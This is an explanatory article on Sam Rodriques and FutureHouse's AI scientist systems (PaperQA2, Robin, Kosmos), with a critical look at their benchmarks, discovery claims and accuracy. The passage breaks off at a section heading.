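# Sam Rodriques on AI scientists for biology and their safety

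## 2020 to 2024: the plan for an AI scientist and its first tests

Sam Rodriques, a physicist and bioengineer, heads two organisations in San Francisco. He founded FutureHouse, a nonprofit research laboratory, with the chemist Andrew White in 2023, and Edison Scientific, a company, grew out of it in 2025. Both build what Rodriques calls an AI scientist, a system of AI agents that carries out several steps of research, such as reading papers, forming hypotheses and analysing data. An agent is a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) that can use tools, such as a literature search or a code interpreter, over many steps towards a goal. Rodriques chose to start with biology, so he has also had to answer people who fear that such a system could help someone make a weapon.

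### A physicist who built measuring tools

According to Freethink's 2024 interview *Can we automate science?*, Rodriques started out in quantum information theory and came to feel that physics had too few unsolved problems left. By the time he finished his physics PhD at MIT, he was working on the brain. *Mapping Cell Types, Dynamics, and Connections in Neural Circuits* (Rodriques, 2019) described tools for measuring neural circuits faster and in larger numbers. One of them, Tickertape, records a cell's activity in strands of RNA, so that sequencing can later recover its timing.

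Another, Slide-seq, maps where genes are active in a piece of tissue. Researchers attach DNA barcodes to tiny beads, spread the beads in a single layer on glass, and read the barcodes to learn which bead lies where. They then lay a thin slice of frozen tissue on top, and each bead catches messenger RNA (the working copies of active genes) from the cells above it. *Spatial Omics Sequencing Based on Microfluidic Array Chips* gives the resolution as 10 micrometres, nearly ten times finer than the first method of this kind.

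Foresight Institute's profile *Sam Rodriques* lists the Applied Biotechnology Lab at the Francis Crick Institute in London as a later post, and his Edison Scientific biography says he ran a lab there only briefly. His interest had moved to how scientists organise their work. MIT's *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2025) traces FutureHouse to his impression during his PhD that neuroscientists might already have all the information they need to explain the brain but not know it, because nobody has time to read all the papers.

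### The Focused Research Organization

In the last main chapter of his thesis, Rodriques argued that academic incentives work against developing and spreading new technologies, and he proposed a different kind of organisation to do it. In September 2020 he and the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone turned the idea into a policy memo for the next US administration, *Focused Research Organizations to Accelerate Science, Technology, and Medicine*. In it, they described a gap between universities and companies. Universities reward individual credit, which discourages large coordinated teams, while companies reward teamwork but have little reason to make things that everyone can use for free. For example, a cheaper way to map brains needs a large engineering team and may not make a profit soon, so it tends not to get built.

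To fill the gap, the memo proposed Focused Research Organizations (FROs), independent teams run like startups and funded for a limited time to build one tool, dataset or process. Each FRO would get $25–75 million over five to seven years, roughly ten times what a typical academic grant provides. It would have a chief executive, full-time staff, and goals specific enough to check against numbers or a concrete design. It would close on a date set in advance, with renewal only in exceptional cases. Rodriques and Marblestone asked for 16 FROs in four years, at a total cost of about $1 billion.

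Philanthropists were the first to fund FROs. Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic venture of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, backed Convergent Research, a nonprofit led by Marblestone that sets up FROs. Convergent Research had launched ten by December 2025, Marblestone said in *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, a conversation that the Federation of American Scientists held with him and Rodriques. A US National Science Foundation (NSF) plan to spend up to $1 billion on independent research teams prompted the conversation. The NSF has since announced $1.5 billion over ten years for a programme of this type.

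FutureHouse only partly fits the FRO model. In *Meet the Humans Building AI Scientists*, a March 2025 interview in Duoto, Rodriques said that FutureHouse is "very much an FRO" because its project is too large for academia and unsuited to a company. But he and his colleagues could not write down clear milestones in 2023, because the idea of an AI scientist was still too vague, and their funding does not stop after five years. These are large exceptions, since concrete goals and a fixed end were central to the 2020 memo. Rodriques has since loosened the rules, telling FAS that the five-year term is a useful guideline for funders and that an organisation's form should follow from its mission.

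### The founding plan

Rodriques (2023) set out the plan in *Announcing FutureHouse* on 1 November 2023. He wrote that new laboratory techniques let biologists test tens or hundreds of thousands of hypotheses in a single experiment, but no one has time to think up that many, or to read the thousands of biology papers that appear each day. Human effort, he wrote, had become a bottleneck alongside data and computing power. FutureHouse aimed to remove that bottleneck within ten years by building "semi-autonomous AIs for scientific research". Rodriques expected these to let each scientist run 10 or 100 times as many experiments and analyses, and to give people around the world access to scientific and medical expertise.

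Rodriques based the plan partly on the hypothesis that developers could already build all the key components of an AI scientist, since people record scientific knowledge in language and language models had become available. He also held that nobody could build one without working scientists. A program can learn Go or Starcraft through practice because each game has rules and a way to win, but science has no equivalent way to score a program's attempts. FutureHouse would therefore run its own wet lab, a laboratory for physical experiments on cells, molecules and organisms, where researchers would use the AI on real projects and find out where it helped.

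His remaining hypothesis, the most ambitious, was that an AI scientist is a key step towards "more capable and better-aligned general intelligences", meaning systems with broad abilities that also do what people want. He argued that building one would lead to more capable systems because science consists of forming a model of the world and revising it under uncertainty, and biology has so many unknowns that a system cannot succeed just by memorising the answers. The post gives no separate argument for "better-aligned". That claim needed more support, because a system can predict experiments well without doing what people want.

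To measure progress, FutureHouse kept a "Challenge Book" of tasks that an AI scientist should be able to do. An easy one was to design primers, the short pieces of DNA that mark out a stretch for copying, for inserting a fluorescent protein gene into a given carrier molecule. A hard one was to explain why a certain cell did not group with the others in a dataset. Rodriques wrote that no AI system in 2023 could do even the simplest. He was optimistic because of ChemCrow, an agent that White had helped to build and that could plan and execute chemical reactions. White explained to Duoto that crows use tools, and FutureHouse later named its agents after the birds. Eric Schmidt funded FutureHouse, White became head of science, and Marblestone joined the board. Rodriques also promised in the post that FutureHouse would put responsible use first, which he thought was easier for a nonprofit.

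Rodriques expected people to keep doing wet-lab work for some time. In 2024 he told Freethink that robots able to handle ordinary pipettes and centrifuges might arrive within five years, but that a robot able to anaesthetise a mouse and inject its tail vein was very far off. He expected AI to read, hypothesise and analyse data much sooner, and to make high-quality discoveries within two to three years.

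### PaperQA2 and the word "superhuman"

Reading came first. In September 2024 FutureHouse published PaperQA2, an agent that answers questions from the scientific literature. A language model on its own often states things that no source supports. The usual remedy is to find relevant passages, paste them into the model's prompt and only then ask for an answer. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, broke this procedure into tools that the agent can call repeatedly:

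1. **Paper search.** The model turns the question into keywords, fetches candidate papers and cuts their text into chunks.
2. **Gather evidence.** A quick similarity measure picks the chunks closest to the question, 30 by default. A language model then reads each chunk, summarises what it contributes to this particular question and scores its relevance.
3. **Citation traversal.** The agent follows citations in both directions from the papers that look useful, and adds what it finds.
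4. **Generate answer.** The best summaries go into a final prompt, and the model writes an answer with citations.

If a search turns up little, the agent can change the keywords and try again. It used 14.5 papers per question on average. Accuracy fell significantly when the researchers made the agent use the same tools in a fixed order, so that it could not go back. Accuracy also fell when they removed the summaries. But weak models summarised poorly, and when GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the summaries, the system did worse than with no summaries at all.

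The test was LitQA2, a benchmark of 248 multiple-choice questions for scoring and comparing AI systems. The questions are about obscure findings in recent papers. Each answer should appear in the body of a paper, never in its abstract, and ideally nowhere else in the literature. Every question includes an option saying there is too little information to answer. For comparison, FutureHouse had people who held or were studying for a PhD in biology or a related science answer the questions. It paid them $3–12 per question, depending on performance. They had about a week and could use any online tool.

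Skarlinski and colleagues scored PaperQA2 and the human biologists on precision and accuracy. Precision is the share of correct answers among the questions answered. PaperQA2 reached 85.2% and the humans 73.8%, a statistically significant lead. Accuracy is the share of correct answers among all questions, and the two tied, with 66.0% for PaperQA2 and 67.7% for the humans. So "superhuman" holds for precision only. The two measures differ because some questions went unanswered. PaperQA2 declined to answer 21.9% of them, and the human averages imply a rate of roughly 8%. PaperQA2 was right about as often as the biologists and gave fewer wrong answers because it declined more often. That is valuable in a research assistant, but it is a narrower result than Rodriques described when he told Freethink that such systems answer "more quickly and more accurately" than people doing the same tasks.

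FutureHouse had also used LitQA2 to design PaperQA2, so the agent might have been tuned to the benchmark's questions. To check, the team wrote 101 new questions after most of the engineering was done. PaperQA2's accuracy on these did not differ significantly from its accuracy on the earlier 147.

In a test of longer writing, WikiCrow, a program that combines several PaperQA2 queries, wrote articles on 240 human genes that already had proper Wikipedia entries. Each article cost about $4.50 and took around eight minutes. Experts graded 375 statements from both sets of articles without knowing which were WikiCrow's. In WikiCrow's articles, 13.5% of statements had a citation that did not support them, against 24.9% in Wikipedia's, and 3.5% had no citation, against 13.6%. WikiCrow also made fewer reasoning errors (12 against 26). A true statement with the wrong reference counted as a citation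 error, and the test did not measure which article covered its gene better.

PaperQA2's weakest result was in finding contradictions between papers. Experts who could see the system's reasoning agreed with 70% of the contradictions it flagged. Other experts, who judged claims from the same passages without seeing that reasoning, agreed with the system on about 60% of claims and with one another on about 76%. Skarlinski and colleagues suspected that the system was overconfident.

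### LAB-Bench and the training of small models

LitQA2 was one part of LAB-Bench, a benchmark that FutureHouse released in 2024 to test practical research skills. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *LABBench2*, describe the original tasks: finding facts in papers and their supplements, reading figures and tables, looking things up in biological databases, manipulating DNA sequences, planning cloning experiments (which splice pieces of DNA together) and finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. To write a protocol question, a specialist takes a working protocol and introduces one error that would certainly spoil the result, such as a changed incubation temperature. The model gets the altered protocol and a description of what went wrong, and must identify the cause. The 2024 version offered a list of possible answers.

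The human baseline on literature questions was the 67.7% accuracy given above. The database, protocol, sequence and cloning questions were very hard for the models of the time, partly because those models had little access to search or DNA software. Safety testers were also interested, because a model that can repair a protocol might help someone who intends harm.

FutureHouse then used some of the questions for training. *Aviary* (Narayanan, Ponnapati and colleagues, 2024) describes mathematically how an agent works through such a question, for example one about how many fragments an enzyme will leave when it cuts a piece of DNA.

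- The *state* s is everything true of the task at that moment, including the DNA sequence and whatever the tools have produced so far.
- The *observation* o is the part of this that the agent receives as text.
- An *action* a is also text, for example a call to a program that simulates the cut. A transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′.
- The *reward* R(s, a) is a number that measures success, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count.

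The agent is then a policy π_θ, a rule that takes an observation and returns an action. Here θ is everything about the agent that training can change, such as the model's weights. These are terms from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training adjusts it towards those that earn a reward.

Narayanan and colleagues used a simple version of it on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download and modify. Without training, the model solved 1% of the DNA sequence questions. The team first trained it to imitate 2,841 successful solutions. It then made its own attempts, and the team trained it on a growing collection of those that scored above a threshold. They repeated this cycle eight times, which raised accuracy by 14 percentage points over imitation alone. Accuracy rose further when the agent tried each question many times and the team took the most common answer,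 reaching 86% with 32 attempts and 89% with 945. The US and UK AI Safety Institutes had reported the best earlier published score, 87%, for Anthropic's much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On LitQA2, the small model rose from 30% to as much as 72% with a single attempt per question. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 89% there by taking the most common answer from repeated attempts.

One attempt at a DNA question cost $0.07 with Claude and $0.00066 with the small trained Llama model, so 32 attempts with the Llama model cost about two cents. Human experts had cost $4–12 per question.

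Some of these results make the machines look more capable than they are. Narayanan and colleagues acknowledge that the humans did not have the same tools. The small model also did better on its training questions than on new ones, a sign that it had partly learned those particular questions. Voting needs answers that fall into a few options, so it suits multiple-choice questions better than open research questions.

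### How the 2024 scores aged

The questions quickly became outdated. In March 2025, White told Duoto that FutureHouse's latest models scored 90% on the literature questions, against about 67% for humans. He compared the questions to trivia, said real science was different, and said FutureHouse wanted to judge its systems over five years by new discoveries. General-purpose models also caught up, and they beat the human score on the original cloning questions.

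The 2026 successor, LABBench2, has more than 1,900 tasks, drops most of the multiple choice, and often requires models to find the right paper, file or database entry themselves. Accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on the old benchmark, depending on the model and the type of task. Laurent and colleagues tested models from around the end of 2025, including GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so these scores will also become outdated. The models read a figure well when given it directly, less well when they had to find it inside a paper, and worst when they had to find the paper first. Specialised databases remained among the hardest sources, even with web search and code. Cloning questions now require a complete protocol, which a program checks by simulating each step. Nobody carries out the protocol in a wet lab, and none of the tasks runs for the days or weeks that a real project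 takes.

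## 2025: public agents, the Robin system and the dispute over AI-made discovery

### Four agents for the public

On 1 May 2025 FutureHouse put four of its agents on a public website. Anyone could use them for free, and laboratories could call them from their own software. Skarlinski, Nadolski and colleagues (2025), in *FutureHouse Platform*, announced them as the first "superintelligent scientific agents" open to the public. Crow searches the literature and gives short answers. Falcon reads more papers, writes long reviews and can query specialist databases. Owl checks whether anyone has done a given piece of research before. Phoenix, a new version of the chemistry agent ChemCrow, helps plan chemistry experiments. It can propose compounds that might bind to a protein, predict how a reaction will turn out, or work out whether a compound is cheaper to buy or to make.

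"Superintelligent" usually describes a system that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task, and the evidence for using the word here was much narrower. On LitQA, FutureHouse's set of literature questions, the three literature agents had higher precision and accuracy than leading general-purpose models with a search tool. The claimed lead over PhD-level researchers was in precision, and only for literature search, as it was for PaperQA2, on which Crow and Falcon are based. Phoenix had been tested less than the other agents.

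Rodriques (2025) opened his own launch post by calling the release the first publicly available AI scientist, but he was more careful after that. He wrote that the agents could not yet do all "(or even most!)" aspects of research autonomously. He said Phoenix was no better than people at planning experiments and made many more mistakes than the other three agents, and he asked users to try to break it. The literature agents' practical advantage was access to the full text of many papers. He wrote that general web search tools can usually access only abstracts, so they miss details of a protocol or the limits of a study. He could easily imagine such agents speeding up the vast majority of scientists' desk work within a year or two.

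### How Robin chose its drugs

FutureHouse announced Robin on 20 May 2025. Robin combines Crow and Falcon with Finch, an agent that analyses experimental data. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) used it for drug repurposing, the search for new medical uses for existing drugs. They argued that the facts behind a new use are often published years before anyone connects them. For example, researchers understood by 2010 how the cancer drug dabrafenib acts on its target, but found only ten years later, by screening many compounds, that the same action protects hearing.

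People chose the disease, dry age-related macular degeneration (dry AMD), which damages sight and has few treatments. A layer of cells at the back of the eye, the retinal pigment epithelium (RPE), swallows and digests debris from the light-sensing cells. This swallowing, called phagocytosis, works less well in people with AMD.

Robin started from the name of the disease. It wrote general questions, sent them to Crow, and used 151 papers to propose ten mechanisms that might cause the damage. Crow then wrote a report on how to test each mechanism in cells, and a language model acting as judge compared the reports in pairs. The top-ranked plan was to look for drugs that make RPE cells engulf more material. Crow reviewed about 400 more papers, Robin proposed 30 existing drug candidates, and Falcon wrote a detailed report on each. The judge then ranked the candidates in a second tournament.

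With 25 or fewer candidates, the judge compares every possible pair. Thirty candidates make 435 pairs, and above 25 the system draws 300 pairs at random. It uses the results to estimate a strength s for each candidate with the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, in which candidate i beats candidate j with probability

s_i / (s_i + s_j).

A win over a strong rival therefore counts for more than a win over a weak one.

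The strengths measure how persuasive the judge finds the case for each drug. Human experts first compared pairs of hypotheses, and the team had another language model turn their choices into the judge's instructions. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten hypotheses were also in the experts' top ten. When shown the same pair again, the judge made the same choice 88% of the time, compared with 61% for the experts, though this consistency doesn't mean it is right about which drug works.

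Robin was also less autonomous than the word "agent" suggests. The first version could call its tools in any order, but it nearly always used the same order, so the team rewrote it as a fixed sequence of steps.

### The experiments and ripasudil

Researchers tested the top five candidates from the ranking (the announcement gives ten). They put each one on human RPE cells for an hour and added beads that glow only in the acidic compartment where a cell digests what it has swallowed. Three hours later they measured the glow of each cell. Robin had suggested using pieces of light-sensing cells, which RPE cells swallow in the eye, but the researchers used beads because those were available. This made the test less like real conditions.

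Finch analysed the results by writing and running code. It has to choose, for example, which cells to exclude as dead or clumped together, and its answers can differ between runs, as human analysts' answers do. Robin can therefore start ten separate analyses of the same data and look for agreement. Finch found that Y-27632, a research compound that blocks the enzyme ROCK, increased phagocytosis. The increase was nearly twofold in the version of the study that *Nature* later published, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Put the Lab in the Loop*, and a human analysis agreed.

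Robin then recommended an RNA experiment to see which genes the compound had made more or less active. A person matched the raw sequences to the human genome, and Finch compared treated with untreated cells. The activity of one gene, ABCA1, had tripled, a rise too large and consistent to be chance (adjusted p = 2 × 10⁻⁸³). ABCA1 encodes a pump that moves cholesterol and other fats out of the cell, and researchers had already linked a related gene, ABCA4, to macular degeneration. Ghareeb and colleagues called ABCA1 a possible new drug target, but the experiment did not test whether it helps the cells clear debris. The team acknowledged that anything that makes cells swallow more might change the same genes.

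In the second round, Robin used the first results to propose new drugs, and people tested ten of them. Ripasudil performed best. It also blocks ROCK, and Japan has approved it for glaucoma. In the preprint, Finch's analysis gave a 7.5-fold increase in phagocytosis with ripasudil over control cells, while a human analysis gave 1.75-fold. Ghareeb and colleagues put the human figure in brackets and did not explain the gap in their main text. They described the two methods as similar, except that the human analyst also removed background signal. They called that signal minimal, so removing it can hardly explain a fourfold gap. The *Nature* version gives 1.89-fold, which is close to the human figure and much more believable.

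Ripasudil's lead over Y-27632 is also uncertain. The researchers used ripasudil at 100 micromolar and Y-27632 at 20, the highest suitable concentrations they found in the literature. They wrote that a definitive comparison would need more doses and longer exposure.

Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) report in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* that they went from the first idea for Robin to submitting the paper in two and a half months. The *Nature* version adds an estimate of the labour saved. According to Clinical Laboratory International's *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia and eye disease drug* (2026), FutureHouse estimates that Robin cuts the mental work of a full cycle from 872–937 human hours to under two. *Eye on AI* (2026), from the American Association for Cancer Research, reports a cut from more than 300 hours to under two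 for the work needed before an experiment can start. These estimates come from the developers and cover desk work. In the lab, the cells had to fill their dish and then grow for another seven days before each phagocytosis test.

### From the preprint to *Nature*

By the time *Nature* published the study on 19 May 2026, Robin's developers were describing the system more modestly. In the 2025 preprint, Ghareeb and colleagues had presented Robin as the first system capable of "fully automating the key intellectual steps of the scientific process". They wrote that they had identified "a novel treatment" for dry AMD, and that no earlier AI system had autonomously discovered and validated a new drug candidate in this way. In the announcement, Rodriques and colleagues went further, writing that people had carried out the physical experiments but that "the intellectual framework was entirely AI-driven".

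A year later Rodriques and colleagues added an update to the same announcement. The main claim is now that Robin was the first multi-agent system for biological discovery to join hypothesis generation, experimental strategy, data analysis and follow-up in one workflow. This claim is about connecting the steps and leaves room for people in each. *Robin* (Ghareeb, 2026) likewise describes "drug-repurposing hypotheses" that the team then tested. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the journal's press release, describes a tool meant to assist rather than replace researchers, with a scientist always in the loop. It adds that the proposed treatments still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

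Some of the stronger language remains. The paper's title still includes "Automating scientific discovery", and the developers still call Robin a "powerful new paradigm". FutureHouse also kept the 2025 announcement below the update, including the phrase "entirely AI-driven".

The preprint relied on ARPE-19, a commercially available line of RPE cells. The *Nature* study added tests in primary human RPE stem cells, which come from human tissue. The update and Ghareeb's summary also give more prominence to KL001, an experimental compound that acts on a cell's daily clock. Robin proposed that changing this clock could increase phagocytosis. To the team's knowledge, nobody had suggested that mechanism before, and nobody had given KL001 to a person. The preprint listed KL001 among its drugs, at 50 micromolar, but did not discuss it in the main text. Neither the update nor Ghareeb's summary gives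 the size of its effect. KL001 is a more original proposal than ripasudil but further from use in patients, because it has no record of safe use in people.

### Was it a discovery?

The first dispute was about how new the ripasudil idea was. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Tran in *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* that the paper had prompted him to check online whether people had already explored the idea. He thought the value of the work depended on the answer.

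Researchers had already explored much of this. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledged that others had suggested ROCK inhibitors for wet AMD, the form in which abnormal blood vessels grow. Schreiter, Vafia and colleagues (2020), in *A Human Retinal Pigment Epithelium-Based Screening Platform*, had screened for compounds that increase phagocytosis in RPE cells. Researchers had also already applied ripasudil to these cells. *Ripasudil alleviated the inflammation of RPE cells by targeting the miR-136-5p/ROCK/NLRP3 pathway* (2020) concerns a different process, inflammation, but describes it as a possible cause of AMD. When Ghareeb and colleagues traced where Robin had got the idea of Y-27632, they found a paper in its literature search showing that the compound improved phagocytosis in human RPE cells that were poor at it.

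The FutureHouse team replied that, to their knowledge, no one else had proposed ROCK inhibitors for dry AMD, and that they would have struggled to reach the idea without their agents. White said that critics on Twitter who called the idea "obvious in retrospect" were showing that they believed it. That is a fair defence of the idea's plausibility, but it does not show that the idea was new. The team also agreed that this was not a "move 37" moment. The phrase refers to the 2016 match between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol, when AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant.

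Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine made a related point in a commentary that accompanied the *Nature* paper. He discussed Robin together with Google's Co-Scientist, a similar system described in *Nature* on the same day. Experts had chosen the most promising of Co-Scientist's ideas for leukaemia, and three of the five drugs tested were active against leukaemia cells. Clinical Laboratory International reports that Elemento wrote that the successful hypotheses from both systems largely recombine facts already in the literature, and that it remains open whether such systems can do more. Ghareeb and colleagues would not disagree that Robin recombines known facts, since they built it to find connections that people had missed. If a new and tested connection between known facts counts as a discovery, the ripasudil result can reasonably be called a modest one. It does not show that an AI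 system can find new biology that goes beyond recombining known facts.

The description "entirely AI-driven" is harder to defend. People chose the disease, designed the sequence of steps, supplied the preferences the judge was based on and replaced the material in the main experiment. AACR adds that the choice of hypotheses to test relied on experts' judgement of feasibility. Finch relied heavily on specialists' instructions to give reliable results, and Robin could outline an experiment but not write a protocol precise enough to follow. White told Tran that people also wrote the manuscript. Kording found the tools interesting but doubted that it was time to take people out of research.

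The study also has not shown that ripasudil treats dry AMD, because all its results come from cells in dishes, as DeepLearning.AI points out. The researchers put the drug directly on the cells. In patients, enough of it would have to reach the back of the eye, and it would have to reduce their vision loss. Doctors already use ripasudil in the eye, and Ghareeb and colleagues expected its known safety to speed up development. But its side effects are common. In a Japanese glaucoma trial described in *Use of Rho kinase Inhibitors in Ophthalmology* (2018), 65.3% of patients who used the drops at the strength Japan later approved had red eyes, against 13.0% on placebo.

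### Checking the answer key

In July 2025 FutureHouse reported that many of the official answers in a prominent benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, were probably wrong. Benchmarks seem to offer a way around the arguments above because each question has an official answer. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, had put together this collection of very hard questions for the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI.

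According to the LessWrong post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* (2025), FutureHouse noticed errors when it ran its literature agent on the exam's chemistry and biology questions. Its team then checked the answers and their reasoning using AI analysis and specialists in both fields. Peer-reviewed research directly contradicted the answers to 29% of the text-only questions (95% confidence interval ±3.7 percentage points). Those answers are not necessarily wrong, since published papers can also be mistaken. FutureHouse also had an interest in the result, because its agent could lose points for correctly reporting literature that disagreed with the answer key.

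FutureHouse blamed the incentives used to build the exam. If its makers want questions that AI models get wrong, a question with a wrong official answer is very likely to meet that goal. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the exam's expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted.

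The exam's makers accepted part of the criticism. They revised their paper and ran their own check, which found an expert disagreement rate of 18% on a health-focused subset. The rate rose to 25% when a single dissenting expert was enough to count against an answer, a rule they noted was close to FutureHouse's. Much of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 29% therefore seems to come from how much disagreement makes an answer count as wrong. Even 18% is large for an exam meant to separate the best models, because a model that answered every question correctly would lose almost a fifth of the marks on that subset.

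In *Where Is All the A.I.-Driven Scientific Progress?* (2025), a December episode of the *New York Times* podcast Hard Fork, Rodriques explained why AI companies put so much effort into mathematics. He agreed that part of the reason is that many of their staff grew up with mathematics competitions, but said that progress in mathematics is also easy to measure. Anyone can tell whether a proof is right, and there is no end of things to prove. He said success is harder to measure in biology. The real success of an AI-designed antibody, for example, would be approval for use in people, perhaps five years later. Researchers at the Arc Institute had used AI to design a virus that infects bacteria, but they could not release it into the wild to see how good it was. He said his own organisation thinks a lot about how to get clear benchmarks for science.

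*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) argues that laboratory testing limits systems like Robin. In mathematics, a program can produce huge numbers of candidate solutions and check each one quickly and cheaply, but in biomedicine each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. Robin had already run into this limit in 2025. It generated hypotheses for ten diseases besides dry AMD, and the preprint reports no laboratory tests of those hypotheses.

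## November 2025 to 2026: Kosmos, Edison Scientific and changing forecasts

Robin had joined several agents in one workflow but could take only a limited number of steps. A language model can process only a certain amount of text at once, so in a long investigation an agent eventually loses track of what it was doing. On 5 November 2025 Rodriques and his colleagues released Kosmos, an AI scientist meant to pursue one research goal through hundreds of smaller tasks. They launched Edison Scientific the same day to sell it.

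### How Kosmos works

A scientist gives Kosmos a research objective and a dataset. According to *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025), the system then works in cycles. In each cycle it starts up to ten tasks in parallel, some for an agent that writes code to analyse data and some for an agent that searches the literature. Summaries of the results go into a "world model", a structured record that all the agents share. Kosmos uses this record to choose the next cycle's tasks, so an analysis can build on a paper that another agent read hours earlier. When the system determines that it has met the objective, it writes three or four reports in which every statement links to a publication or to the code behind it.

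A Kosmos run takes up to 12 hours. On average, Kosmos reads 1,500 papers and writes 42,000 lines of code per run, nearly ten times as much code as Robin wrote. Rodriques told Hard Fork that each run uses models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and that his team had trained others for specific tasks.

Rodriques and Hinks (2025), in *Kosmos*, set a promotional price of $200 a run and compared the system to a reagent kit, to be used on valuable targets rather than casual questions. They warned that it often follows unproductive tangents or pursues statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant results, so the team often runs it several times on the same objective. The launch version could handle only about 5 gigabytes of data and handled raw images and sequencing files poorly. It also could not fetch public datasets, and users could not redirect it during a run.

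### How often it was right

To check accuracy, Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports that they considered representative. Expert scientists tried to reproduce each statement or find support for it, without seeing Kosmos's code or citations. They found 79.4% of the statements accurate. The rate was 85.5% for data analysis and 82.1% for claims from the literature, but only 57.9% for interpretations that combined the two. The last rate is very rough, since the percentages imply that only 19 statements were interpretations, 11 of them accurate. The low rate is still a concern, because interpretation turns an analysis into a discovery. Mitchener and colleagues thought it was probably low because Kosmos confuses statistical significance with scientific value.

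Rodriques told Hard Fork that a person given the same job as Kosmos would be right about as often. But each finding in a Kosmos report rests on about 25 claims. At Kosmos's average accuracy, about five of them would be wrong, and only an expert who checked them could tell which. *Performance of our Platform Agents* (Laurent, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) describes Kosmos as extremely difficult to benchmark because it is so complex.

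### "Six months" of work

The best-known claim about Kosmos is that one run does six months of a scientist's work. Rodriques and Hinks explain that this figure came from polling early users, who supplied research objectives, received the results and estimated how long they would have needed to reach the same conclusions. The average across seven scientists was 6.14 months for a 20-cycle run, with a standard deviation of 2.49 months. Rodriques and Hinks were very sceptical at first, and they call such estimates "intrinsically suspect". The sample was also small and came from groups collaborating on the project.

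They offered two other estimates in support. One adds up the work in a run, at 15 minutes per paper and two hours per data analysis:

1,500 papers × 0.25 hours + 166 analyses × 2 hours = 707 hours

That is about 4.1 months at 174 hours a month. But an expert would probably skip most of the 1,500 papers, so this estimate measures the work Kosmos did rather than the work the finding required. The other estimate comes from three findings that people had made before Kosmos reproduced them. The original work had taken about four months in each case, though Rodriques and Hinks acknowledge that they don't know how much of that time the scientists had spent on the finding. On Hard Fork, Rodriques blurred the two methods by describing the six-month figure as the time that collaborators had actually taken to make findings that Kosmos later reproduced.

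Rodriques and Hinks also used the result to question METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. They cite its estimate that GPT-5 can complete tasks that take a human roughly four hours. In their own tally, however, a Kosmos run consists of many tasks that each take two hours or less. Kosmos's advance was in coordinating these short tasks, which is compatible with METR's estimate.

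Longer runs seemed more valuable to the users, who estimated that a 20-cycle run was equivalent to roughly twice as much human work as a five-cycle run. Rodriques and Hinks suspect that this trend would eventually reverse, because longer runs are more likely to result in pursuing chance correlations.

### Seven findings

Three of the seven findings in the report reproduced earlier work on chemical changes in the brains of cooled mice, the effect of humidity on making a type of solar cell, and the statistical pattern of connections between neurons. The neuron paper was public before the training cutoff of the models in Kosmos, so those models might have learned its results. Mitchener and colleagues repeated that run with older models and got the same main results.

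The other four, which Rodriques and Hinks call new contributions, vary in novelty. Mitchener and colleagues class two of them, on heart scarring and type 2 diabetes, as new support for existing discoveries, and a third as a new method for timing events in Alzheimer's disease. They present only the fourth as a discovery that human researchers had missed. In ageing mice, genes for enzymes called flippases were less active in neurons of the entorhinal cortex, a brain region that Alzheimer's affects early. A neuron short of these enzymes may display a signal that prompts immune cells to eat it. The team found a similar drop in data from people with early Alzheimer's pathology. These findings concern gene activity and do not show that immune cells eat the neurons. Laboratory tests were under way when Kosmos launched.

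### The diabetes variant

Rodriques chose the diabetes finding as his example on Hard Fork. Researchers have linked thousands of genetic variants to type 2 diabetes, but they usually don't know how a variant changes the risk. The team gave Kosmos public data on thousands of variants and asked how some of them protect people. Kosmos devised its own score to rank them:

score = PIP × (1 + C + E)

- *PIP* is the estimated probability that the variant itself affects the risk, and is not merely inherited alongside the real cause.
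- *C* counts how many of three kinds of data fit the protective effect: how open the DNA is, how active a gene is, and how much of its protein there is.
- *E* adds one point if the variant is predicted to disrupt a site where a regulatory protein binds, and another if experiments support that site.

The highest possible score is therefore 6, which the variant rs9379084 received. Kosmos then examined five genes around the variant and found that ATF3, one of the regulatory proteins whose binding the variant might affect, controls two of them, including SSR1. It proposed that the protective version of the variant increases ATF3's binding, closes up DNA in the insulin-producing islets of the pancreas, and changes SSR1's activity.

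People checked this hypothesis against existing data, some of which fits. Earlier studies in cells and animals connect SSR1 to insulin, and the DNA around the variant is predicted to regulate SSR1 in a separate dataset. The link to ATF3 is weak because it was significant in only one of several databases (p = 0.042). Mitchener and colleagues also cite a population analysis as suggesting that higher SSR1 levels go with higher diabetes risk, but they report a negative score (Z = −7.2), which ordinarily means that more SSR1 goes with lower risk.

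Rodriques told Hard Fork that the variant was not in a gene. Mitchener and colleagues call it a missense variant, which lies in a gene and changes the protein that gene encodes, so it might protect people through the altered protein without involving SSR1. Kosmos's hypothesis is worth testing in a laboratory, but the evidence does not establish a mechanism. Rodriques thought it unlikely to provide a new drug target.

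### From nonprofit to company

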